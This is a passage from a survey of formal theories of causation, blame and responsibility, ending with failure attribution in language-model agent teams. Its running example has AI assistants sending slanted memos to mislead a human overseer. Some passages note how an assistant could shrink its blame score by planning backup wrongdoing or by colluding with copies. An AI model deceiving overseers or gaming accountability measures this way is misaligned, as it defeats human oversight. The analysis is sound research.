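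Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare ways to divide the blame when a team of agents performs worse than it could have. One is marginal contribution, which is how much the result would improve if one agent alone changed its behavior. Another is the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's effect over every possible group of the others that could change too, with equal weight for each group. Applied to the board, with refusal as the better result, the measures give:

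| Measure | 3–2 vote | 4–1 vote | 5–0 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern degree | 1 each, total 3 | 1/2 each, total 2 | 1/3 each, total 5/3 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 each, total 3 | 0 each | 0 each |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4 each, total 3/4 | 3/8 each, total 3/2 | 3/8 each, total 15/8 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each, total 1 | 1/4 each, total 1 | 1/5 each, total 1 |

Marginal contribution shares the but-for test's weakness, assigning no blame when the vote isn't close. The Shapley value is the only method that always distributes exactly the total, treats agents with equal contributions equally, and bases an agent's blame only on its marginal contributions, never lowering the blame when these rise. It removes the saving for a company that pays every penalty. But each assistant's share still shrinks as more join, and may eventually be too small to deter any of them.

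Triantafyllou and colleagues also show that the Shapley value can give an agent more blame for behavior that improves the team's result. Suppose assistant A can hand a safety review to assistant B or do a quick check itself. The review is worth 10 if B does it properly, but B neglects it, so handing it over produces 0. The quick check is worth 1 whatever B does. If A hands over the review, the team falls 10 short of its best possible result, and the Shapley value assigns 0.5 of this shortfall to A and 9.5 to B. If A does the quick check, the shortfall is only 9, but A's share rises to 4.5 because B alone could no longer have improved the result. An assistant trained to minimize its Shapley share would therefore learn to hand over the review, even though the quick check produces a better result.

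Courts don't always divide responsibility. Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law under which one wrongdoer's responsibility does not decrease when another also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy together break a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, the owner can sometimes recover the full $100 from Suzy. A regulator could hold each developer liable for the whole penalty and leave them to settle their shares among themselves.

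### Groups that could have coordinated

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts from a measure of how much an agent believed it could reduce the probability of an outcome, and at what cost. In one example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes that holding back would make almost no difference. By this measure, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, even though the group is clearly to blame.

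Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first calculate the blameworthiness of the group, by comparing what it did with what it could have brought about by coordinating:

δ · (N − max(c₂ − c₁, 0)) / N

Here δ is how much the alternative would have reduced the probability of the outcome, or 0 if it would not have. The group's expected costs are c₁ for what it did and c₂ for the alternative, and a larger N gives these costs less weight. The group's blameworthiness is the highest value over all feasible alternatives. It is close to 0 if the fishermen have no common language and cannot coordinate, and high if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. The Shapley value then divides the group's blameworthiness among its members.

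In their main example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members acting together could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost another 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and her own is about 0.073. If switching her vote cost only 500, her blameworthiness would rise to about 0.120 and the group's would stay the same. A member who held the original beliefs but voted yes would still have a blameworthiness of about 0.022, presumably because she could have put pressure on the others.

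On this approach, five copies of one model that share a message channel could get high blame scores for sending slanted memos, because they could easily have agreed to be honest. Five assistants from companies with no contact might get much lower scores for the same memos. A developer could then lower the copies' scores by cutting the channel, though cutting it might be desirable anyway if it makes collusion harder.

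Some philosophers doubt that group blame is always divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss an argument by Cooper, who compares collective responsibility to a stew whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a definite fraction of it. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that individual shares add up to the group's blame.

### Objections to 1/(k + 1)

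*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition". A lone voter who decides an election 1–0 has degree 1, and so does each member of the majority in a 100–99 vote, although a member of that majority might reasonably say that many others voted the same way. The Shapley value distinguishes these cases, giving 1 to the lone voter and 1/100 to each member of the majority. Halpern also suggests that the degree could fall exponentially, as 1/2ᵏ. This would lower each voter's degree in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32, diluting responsibility in a crowd even further.

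The formula also does not account for how much each agent contributed. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say that each person has degree 1/2, and propose to give the first a larger share by weighting the variables. An agent's degree would be its weight divided by the sum of its weight and the weights of the variables that must change. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so both people are but-for causes with degree 1, and the weighted formula also gives both 1. The proposal works better if either load alone would have collapsed the porch. The unweighted degrees are then 1/2 each, and weighting changes them to 0.9 and 0.1.

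Another problem is that the degree of responsibility can depend on what other agents could have done. Suppose one assistant persuades four members of the five-member board and a second persuades one. If the model allows the first assistant to persuade anywhere from none to four members, the second has degree 1/2, since the member it persuaded would be decisive if the first had persuaded only two. If the first can persuade only all four or none, the second has degree 0. Halpern discusses the same problem for voters who control blocks of votes. In one of his examples, a voter with eight votes and a voter with three support the same candidate, and each is allowed to split their votes. The second voter has degree 1/2, and this would be true even if they had one vote and the first had a thousand.

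Evidence from human judgments gives the formula partial support. Halpern cites 2010 experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people seemed to assign responsibility roughly as the formula does. But later work by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggests that people also consider how many different changes would make an agent decisive. Halpern replies that a small modification to the formula could account for this. Three of the eight possible changes to the larger block would make the three-vote block decisive, so the voter who controls the three-vote block would have a degree of responsibility of 3/8. Halpern has not worked out the consequences of this modification. A developer also could not determine which penalty works best solely from evidence about how people assign responsibility.

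An agent can lower its own degree of responsibility by planning further wrongdoing, which is a more serious objection for anyone who sets penalties. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and succeeds with the first. The assassin's degree is 1 if it would not have used the second chance, but only 1/2 if it would have used it after passing up the first, because the victim then survives only if both actions change. An assistant could likewise halve its degree by scheduling a second slanted memo in case the first one failed.

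Their replacement ignores further changes to the agent's own actions, so the assassin has degree 1 in both cases. It also averages over all the causes in which the agent takes part, with user-chosen weights, whereas the original formula uses only the cause that gives the highest degree. This fix works only if the model identifies which actions belong to the same agent. If a second copy of the assistant holds the reserve memo and the model treats it as a separate agent, the discount applies again.

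### Graded measures for probabilistic models

The measures above that count changes are hard to use when an overseer's decision involves chance or the model has thousands of variables. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for such models called probabilistic causal impact. The score combines whether the outcome would have changed if a candidate cause had changed with whether the outcome would have persisted if the candidate had stayed the same. The Halpern–Pearl definitions require at least one witness that reveals a dependence, whereas this score averages over many possible sets of variables to hold fixed, which a computer can sample at random.

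Their main example is a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit score would not have got her the loan, much as removing either memo in the preempted version would not have changed the approval. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, tends to divide responsibility about equally between gender and credit. Probabilistic causal impact ranks gender higher, because it includes cases that hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. For the same reason, it should rank a memo the overseer read above one the overseer never opened.

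Weighting the witnesses also lets the score reflect how ordinary the circumstances were. Someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump can get a higher score than someone whose match starts a fire only because it lights a squirrel's tail and the squirrel runs to the pump. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The score also matched actual causality in all ten of their checks on a synthetic model, which included overdetermination and preemption. However, random sampling can miss a rare witness, and averaging over many irrelevant witnesses can hide its effect.

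*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) presents measures of an agent's agency and apparent intention that investigators can use to judge responsibility after an autonomous system causes harm.

Computing probabilistic causal impact requires a full causal model from which one can sample what would have happened otherwise. Different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well, so two models might predict an overseer's approvals with equal accuracy but imply different degrees of responsibility for an assistant.

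## Responsibility when someone else would have acted anyway

In the preempted version of the approval case, assistant A may know before it sends its slanted memo that B has another one ready. A's developer could then argue that the memo made no difference, because the overseer would have approved anyway. This argument fails as a claim about causation under most definitions that handle preemption, since the overseer read A's memo and not B's. But responsibility also depends on what an agent believed when it acted, and the excuse holds under some formal definitions of responsibility.

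### The causal and epistemic conditions

Most formal accounts of responsibility for an outcome contain a causal condition, which requires that the agent's action caused the outcome, and an epistemic condition, which concerns what the agent could foresee. In the 2023 paper on AI systems, Beckers gives the example of a train that hits a car crossing the tracks illegally. The train's driver helped to cause the resulting death but is not responsible for it, because the driver could not have known it would happen.

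Beckers's general statement of the epistemic condition requires the agent to believe that it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. This is circular, and the definitions below remove the circularity in different ways. Accounts of responsibility usually also require that the agent controlled its action, which leads philosophers into disputes about free will. For current AI systems, Beckers suggests a more mundane test, under which a system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program.

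*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) uses similar conditions. The agent must have chosen autonomously, contributed causally to the outcome and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The paper assumes that agents know the outcome of every combination of actions and are uncertain only about what others will do. The approval case fits this assumption fairly well if A knows how the overseer works but does not know whether B is ready.

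### Three definitions

Let Pr(o | a) be the probability, judged before the agent acts, that outcome o will occur if the agent does a. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from how much more likely a makes the outcome than an alternative a′ would have:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(o | a) − Pr(o | a′))

They multiply δ by the cost factor that Friedenberg and Halpern later applied to groups, (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N, where c is the cost of an action to the agent. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of this product over all the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost factor can bring Bob's degree of blameworthiness close to 0.

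The degree applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it would save none of the first five but would cut the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. If pulling the lever has no downside, a bystander who does not pull it has degree 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

Blameworthiness in this sense depends only on the situation before the action. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will stay silent, B's degree of blameworthiness for sending a slanted memo is 0.5, even if the overseer never opens it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also treat causation and intention as parts of moral responsibility, but they do not combine all three in one formula. To compare their approach with others, Beckers constructs a definition from it. Under this definition, an agent is responsible if its action caused the outcome according to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl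 definition and some alternative action would have made the outcome less likely.

Braham and van Hees look at the probability of causing the outcome instead. In Beckers's translation into causal models, the agent's action must be a direct NESS cause of the outcome, and some alternative must have been less likely to be one:

Pr(a causes o) > Pr(a′ causes o)

Beckers's own definition uses CNESS, which counts an action as a cause if some alternative would not have produced the outcome by the same route. The action must be a CNESS cause, and there must be an alternative a′ that satisfies one of these conditions:

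1. Pr(o | a) > Pr(o | a′)
2. Pr(o | a) = Pr(o | a′) and Pr(a causes o) > Pr(a′ causes o)

To avoid responsibility, an agent should first make the outcome as unlikely as it can. If several actions do this equally well, it should choose the one least likely to cause the outcome.

Beckers justifies this order with an example of a bomb that has two switches and three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on (D₁ = S₁ ∧ ¬S₂), the second if only switch 2 is on (D₂ = S₂ ∧ ¬S₁), and the third whenever switch 1 is on (D₃ = S₁). The bomb explodes if any detonator works. Assassin 2 controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Assassin 1 will turn on switch 1.

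| Assassin 2's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that the choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Assassin 2 causes the explosion by turning switch 2 on only if switch 1 is off, because if switch 1 is on, the third detonator sets off the bomb without his help. If he leaves switch 2 off, the bomb explodes only if switch 1 is on. The first and third detonators then both work, and the first works only because switch 2 is off. Leaving switch 2 off is therefore one of two sufficient causes of the explosion, even though it does not make an explosion more likely.

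Assassin 2 turns his switch on, Assassin 1 does not, and the bomb explodes. Assassin 2 chose the action less likely to cause the explosion, which satisfies Braham and van Hees's demand, so he is not responsible on their account. This is hard to accept, because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and without him there would have been none. Beckers obtains the same probabilities of causation with the NESS, CNESS and 2015 Halpern–Pearl definitions, so changing the definition of cause does not avoid this result.

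The second condition addresses a firing squad in which ten trained soldiers shoot a prisoner, each certain that the others will shoot. The probability of death is 1 whether or not any one soldier shoots, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree is 0 for all ten. Beckers calls it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. Under the second condition, every soldier is responsible, because not shooting would have lowered that soldier's probability of causing the death without making the death more likely.

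Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly answer this, as they do for the overfishing fishermen, by treating the group as a single agent, whose degree of blameworthiness is then close to 1. But this does not settle whether a soldier, or an AI assistant working among copies of itself, should take part.

### How much a likely backup excuses

To turn his definition into a degree of responsibility, Beckers compares the agent's action with the best one available. Let a″ be the action that minimizes the probability of the outcome and, if several do so, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. An agent that is not responsible has degree 0. Otherwise its degree is:

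d = Pr(o | a) − Pr(o | a″) + α · max(0, Pr(a causes o) − Pr(a″ causes o))

The weight α expresses how much causing the outcome matters apart from making it more likely. Assassin 2's degree is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for any α, because the second difference is negative and so does not count.

Suppose that in the preempted version of the approval case, assistant A thinks there is a 0.9 chance that B has a memo ready. The overseer is then certain to approve if A sends its memo, and has a 0.9 chance of approving if A stays silent. If we ignore costs, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree is the difference, 0.1. Beckers's degree is 0.1 + α, because A's memo is certain to be a CNESS cause of the approval and A's silence would not be one.

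| Situation in which A acts and the overseer approves | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Beckers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1 + α |
| Preempted or overdetermined, B has a 0.9 chance of being ready | 0.1 | 0.1 + α |
| Preempted or overdetermined, B certain to be ready | 0 | α |
| Early preemption, B has a 0.9 chance of stepping in | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1α |
| Early preemption, B certain to step in | 0 | 0 |
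| Switch between two memos | 0 | 0 |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure makes the excuse stronger as the number of possible backups grows. If ten colleagues each have an independent 50% chance of being ready with a slanted memo, A's degree is below 0.001. Beckers's α prevents this in the preempted and overdetermined versions, but he does not say how large α should be.

In early preemption, where B sends a memo only if A does not, α gives much less protection. CNESS also counts A's silence as a cause of the approval, because it prompts B to step in. If B is certain to step in, approval follows whatever A does, and either choice would count as a cause of it. Neither condition in Beckers's definition then holds, so A is not responsible. The switch has the same equations and therefore the same result, which is easier to accept in that case.

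This partly fixes a problem with rules based on CNESS alone, which is that A breaks a rule against causing the approval whatever it does. If the rule instead forbids A to be responsible for an approval, A can always obey it by choosing a″. But if B is certain to step in, A also obeys the rule by sending its slanted memo.

The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. If A could also warn the overseer, who would then refuse, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness for sending the memo rises from 0.1 to 1, and the degree for staying silent is 0.9. If warning the overseer costs A 50 units more than either of its other options and N is 100, these degrees fall to 0.5 and 0.45. For praise, they compare an action only with a default action, usually doing nothing. Otherwise, Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival merely for not shooting him.

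The result depends on whose beliefs go into the formula, as it does with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame. If the formula used the assistant's own beliefs, a developer could lower the assistant's degree by training it to assume that every other assistant has a slanted memo ready.

Even when agents have accurate beliefs, one agent's reputation affects how responsible its colleagues are. Beckers imagines two assassins who both shoot, one known to be reliable and the other known to almost never shoot. The reliable one has the higher degree of responsibility, because he could expect the victim to survive if he didn't shoot. In experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado, people judged the same way when either action was enough, but held the agent who acted out of character more responsible when both actions were necessary. By Beckers's reasoning, a normally honest assistant that slants a memo alongside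 a habitual offender has a small degree of responsibility, apart from α.

Some definitions of cause can excuse an agent regardless of what it expected. In a case that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once, though any one shot would have been enough to kill. Nobody would have fired without the leader's decision, so under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition the leader alone is a cause of the death, and the others are not even part of one. Similarly, an orchestrating agent that sends a slanted memo and has its sub-agents send more would be the only cause of the approval. CNESS also counts the gang members and the sub-agents as causes, and Beckers's second condition makes them responsible even if they were sure that the leader would act.

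### Frankfurt cases

Philosophers have discussed agents who could not avoid an outcome mainly in connection with the principle of alternate possibilities, the claim that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) set out to refute this principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*.

Frankfurt begins with coercion. Jones has already decided for his own reasons to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and obeys, the threat excuses him. But suppose he acts only on his earlier decision, though he would otherwise have given in to the threat. Frankfurt thinks Jones is then fully responsible, although the threat left him no reasonable alternative. Coercion excuses a person because the threat explains the action, and in the second case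 Jones's own decision explains it.

A defender of the principle could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a person, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will force him to do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt argues that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had no effect on what he did.

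One objection is that Jones still has a tiny alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would make Black intervene. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* give Frankfurt's answer that such a sign comes before any decision and has no moral significance of its own. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects to the setup itself, arguing that if Black's device made Jones's movements unavoidable, they would not be Jones's actions, so the device could not make him perform the same action.

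Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the weaker principle that people are responsible for what they did only if on some occasion they were able to act otherwise. Under this principle, an assistant that recruited its own backup could still be held responsible, even if it could no longer prevent the approval when it sent its memo.

The formal versions concern responsibility for an outcome rather than for an action. Jones poisons Smith, and if he had not, Black would have given Jones a gun and made him shoot Smith. This is early preemption, so the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death under the NESS, CNESS and 2015 Halpern–Pearl definitions. If Jones does not know about Black, he believes that Smith's life depends on his choice, and Beckers, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, can hold him responsible. In both accounts, Jones's responsibility depends on his belief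 about Black and not on whether Black is there, which agrees with Frankfurt.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner disagree with Frankfurt if Jones knows about Black. They give Jones degree 0 if he is certain that Black would succeed, even though he intends to kill Smith. They find this reasonable and compare it with voting for a candidate whom the army will install even if he loses. They add that nobody could be certain of the army's success, so the voter's degree would be low but not 0. Frankfurt, however, held Jones fully responsible in the case where Jones is threatened, although Jones also knew there that he would end up doing the same thing either way.

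Beckers's answer for a Jones who is certain of Black depends on a small modeling choice. In his model, the poisoning has a direct arrow to the death, while Jones's refraining would lead to the death through Black's manipulation and the shooting. The poison's direct route counts as part of that longer one, so refraining would not be a CNESS cause, and the second condition makes Jones responsible. If the model also includes a variable for whether Smith drinks the poison, the two routes share only their endpoints. Refraining then becomes a CNESS cause as well, and Jones is no longer responsible. It is difficult to see why his responsibility should depend on whether the model includes that variable.

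Braham and Van Hees say in the published version of their paper that their theory handles the Frankfurt example through a condition called the avoidance potential, which is meant to capture whether one could reasonably demand that the agent act otherwise. Beckers disputes this because their framework represents what Black does as a strategy, so Black's readiness to intervene counts as a cause of Smith's death even though he did nothing. Braham and Van Hees concede that their causal test cannot handle such conditional strategies, but reply that the example is about Jones.

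### Strategies for preventing the outcome

Much recent work in computer science keeps a version of the principle that Frankfurt rejected. In this version, an agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call this counterfactual responsibility. They attribute the principle behind it to Frankfurt, although he stated it only to argue that it is false.

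Naumov and Tao use the launch of nuclear missiles as an example. The president must authorize a launch, and two officers sitting twelve feet apart must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, since any one of them could have stopped the launch. But if the country is under attack and the president doesn't authorize a response, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused, and neither officer could have launched without the president. Naumov and Tao call this a responsibility gap. Other writers use the term for a different problem, in which the agent that acted, such as an AI system, is not the kind of thing one can hold responsible.

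The overdetermined version of the approval case has such a gap if the overseer mechanically approves whenever a slanted memo arrives. Neither assistant can guarantee a refusal, since the other might send a memo, so neither is responsible for the approval, even if each thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other will send one. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, each would then have a degree of 0.999. If both stay silent, both are responsible for the refusal, because either could have guaranteed approval.

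Responsibility gaps give people a reason to arrange things so that nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees attribute this concern to the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Under the strategic definition, a company could keep its assistants from being responsible just by giving each of them a possible backup.

Naumov and Tao prove that a decision process in which everyone can see all earlier moves has no gaps exactly when it is what they call an elected dictatorship, in which every possible course of events passes through a point where some agent can guarantee either outcome. In one example, a dean can decide a question or refer it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean could have guaranteed either one and is therefore responsible whatever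 the committee decides.

A human overseer who has the final say and can ignore every memo is in the same position as the dean. The process then has no gaps, but only because the overseer is responsible for every approval and refusal. The assistants are not responsible for any of the approvals, however misleading their memos were.

Limited information can change who is responsible for a wrong decision, meaning approval of a bad proposal or refusal of a good one. Naumov and Tao give the example of drawing straws, where Bob could avoid the short straw by pulling the other one but doesn't know which is which. They hold that an agent should be responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome and knew which strategy would do so. An overseer who can't tell a slanted memo from an honest one may not know this. Naumov and Tao also show that, among decision processes with such limits, those without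 responsibility gaps form a class strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) also studies diffusion, in which two or more agents are responsible for the same bad outcome and can blame each other. In the river example, if the fish die only when both companies pollute, either company could have saved them by not polluting, so both are responsible.

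In one model, agents each act once, in a fixed order, and see all earlier actions. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in costumes of the same color. Each can wear red, white or blue. If they choose independently and wear three different colors, nobody is responsible for the team's disqualification. If Ann chooses first and the team is disqualified, Bob and Charles are both responsible, because each could have matched her. If she chooses last, only she is responsible, because she could have matched one of the men. The right order can therefore remove a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, without creating diffusion, where more than one agent is.

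Making decision-makers act in turn does not always close a responsibility gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board refuses, the governor can no longer prevent the execution, but the board alone could not have prevented it either, since the governor might have refused. Reversing the order does not help. Either refusal is enough for the execution to go ahead, just as either memo is enough for approval in the overdetermined version, so making the assistants take turns would not close the gap there.

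Checking for gaps or diffusion can be hard when a compact logical formula describes the process. To rule out gaps, one must show that for every sequence of actions with a bad outcome, some agent had an action that would have prevented it, whatever the later agents did. This alternation of "every", "some" and "whatever" makes the problem complete for Π₃, the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete. Surprisingly, Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking for both at once is only Π₂-complete, one level below checking for gaps alone.

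### Connecting strategies with causes and probabilities

The strategic definition is lenient toward the two assistants because it requires a strategy to work whatever the other agents do. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) relaxes this requirement, so that a strategy need only work when the other agents act according to the causal model's equations. The paper converts a causal model into a game in which agents move in the order that the equations imply. Apart from the requirement that a cause be minimal, an agent's action is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the agent had such a strategy in this game for avoiding the outcome.

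The running example is a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The detector signals an obstacle and the assistant brakes, which prevents a collision. The detector and the assistant could each have caused a collision by acting differently while the other agents followed the model, and the signal and the braking are both but-for causes of the safe outcome.

For the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, the witness variables are held at their actual values before the game is built. In the preempted approval case, B's memo stays unread, so A can avoid the approval by staying silent. The result explains how the two traditions are related, but it does not help an investigator find causes, because the investigator must already know the witness. It also covers only deterministic models and one context at a time.

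In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) include chance in their definition of responsibility. For each group of agents, they calculate the probability of the outcome if the group keeps to its actual strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent that outcome. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value for these probabilities.

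In one example, two cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. They crash unless at least one stops. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second would have had a 0.6 chance.

| Cars that keep to not braking | Probability of a crash if the rest brake |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car's degree of responsibility, averaged over the two possible orders, is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car's is higher because it had a better chance of stopping. The degrees add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided together.

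In the overdetermined approval case, this measure assigns each assistant a responsibility of 1/2, whatever it expected the other to do. A backup therefore halves A's responsibility but does not remove it. But in the preempted version, B also receives 1/2 even though nobody read its memo, because the memo would have been sufficient if A had stayed silent.

Mu and Najib also study agents that weigh their rewards against a penalty for responsibility. They give a method for finding strategies where no agent would gain by changing only its own, and show that the method needs only polynomial memory for certain kinds of goals. An assistant trained on such an objective would still send a slanted memo whenever the reward for an approval exceeded the penalty for its share of responsibility. A colleague with another memo ready would reduce that share.

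## Finding who caused a failure in teams of AI agents

Developers already face a practical version of these questions when a team of language-model agents gets a task wrong, because they have to search a long log of messages and tool calls to work out which agent to fix. Researchers call this failure attribution. Most of them look for the "decisive error". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

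### Decisive errors and the but-for test

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a step in a failed run a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. Formally, agent i's step t is a decisive error if Z(τ̃^(i,t)) = 0, where τ is the log of the failed run, τ̃^(i,t) is the run as it would have gone with that step corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest is the root cause. This is the but-for test with a correct action as the only alternative, plus a rule for choosing among but-for causes.

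When a failure needed two errors, that rule blames only the earlier one. In one of the paper's examples, a team of agents has to find a place within a five-minute walk, and its answer ignores this limit. It is unclear whether the orchestrating agent at step 14 or the web-browsing agent at step 16 is to blame. If correcting either step would have saved the run, the definition blames the orchestrator only because it acted first.

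Zhang and colleagues' definition does worse when either of two errors was enough to cause the failure. Suppose an overseer approves a bad proposal after assistant A sends a slanted memo at step 3 and assistant B sends another at step 7. The definition corrects one step and adjusts the later steps to fit. If B would have written honestly after seeing an honest memo from A, correcting step 3 reverses the failure, and A alone is the root cause. If B would have sent a slanted memo anyway, the overseer still approves when either step alone is corrected, so there is no decisive error. Under this definition, the root cause is therefore either A or nobody, but never both assistants. In the preempted version, where B's memo is ready whatever A does, it is nobody.

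*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fallback for failures that no single correction would have reversed. In those cases, the decisive error is the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. This helps when failure comes in degrees, but an approval is all or nothing, so correcting either memo alone doesn't reduce the failure at all, and the two memos tie.

Their method, also called DCFA, has further trouble with this case. It draws an arrow from one step to a later one only if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one. Neither memo was necessary for the approval, so neither gets an arrow to it. To evaluate a step, DCFA prompts a language model to imagine a log in which everything up to that step is correct and the rest is unchanged. With two sufficient memos, the imagined run first succeeds when the correction reaches step 7, so DCFA identifies B as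 the cause, whereas the definition, on its more generous reading, identified A.

### Benchmark results

Zhang and colleagues built the main benchmark, Who&When, from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems on 184 tasks. Its annotations link each failure to one agent and one step. Agent accuracy is the share of logs for which a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, because agents usually act more than once.

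The best accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Later methods did much better. CHIEF, a method by Wang, Wu and colleagues, breaks a log into subtasks, has a language model write acceptance criteria for each, and works backward from the subtasks that failed. It ignores errors that the agents later corrected. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports gains from first filtering out irrelevant parts of the log, and *BLADE* (2026) includes both natural failures and failures that researchers injected.

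| Method | Logs | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CHIEF, February 2026 | Who&When, hand-crafted systems | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, February 2026 | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace, August 2026 | Two subsets combined | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| BLADE, October 2026 | Average of five subsets | 66.8% | 57.6% |

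The rows use different sets of logs, so they don't give a strict ranking. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports better step accuracy than CHIEF on both parts of Who&When. The hand-crafted systems are harder partly because their logs have up to 130 steps.

Most of these methods rely on a language model's judgment, which can be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that can run code and tests while investigating whether an agent or a badly designed task was at fault. Its best version agreed with human judgments almost as well as humans agree with one another. Weaker models blamed the task too often and made up plausible defenses of the agent.

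All these figures measure agreement with a single labeled step per log. Such a benchmark cannot record that two errors were each enough to cause the failure, so even perfect accuracy would not show that a method handles overdetermination or preemption. Urbaniak and colleagues' checks covered both, but not on agent logs.

### Causal Agent Replay

One can run the agents again instead of asking a model to judge a log. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model. At each step k, the agent is in a state s_k, which includes its instructions and the message history. It samples an action a_k from its policy, and a tool returns a result. A user-supplied function then scores the outcome.

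To test step k, Shah's program keeps all earlier steps unchanged, has the same agent choose again at step k, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how much less often the bad outcome occurs.

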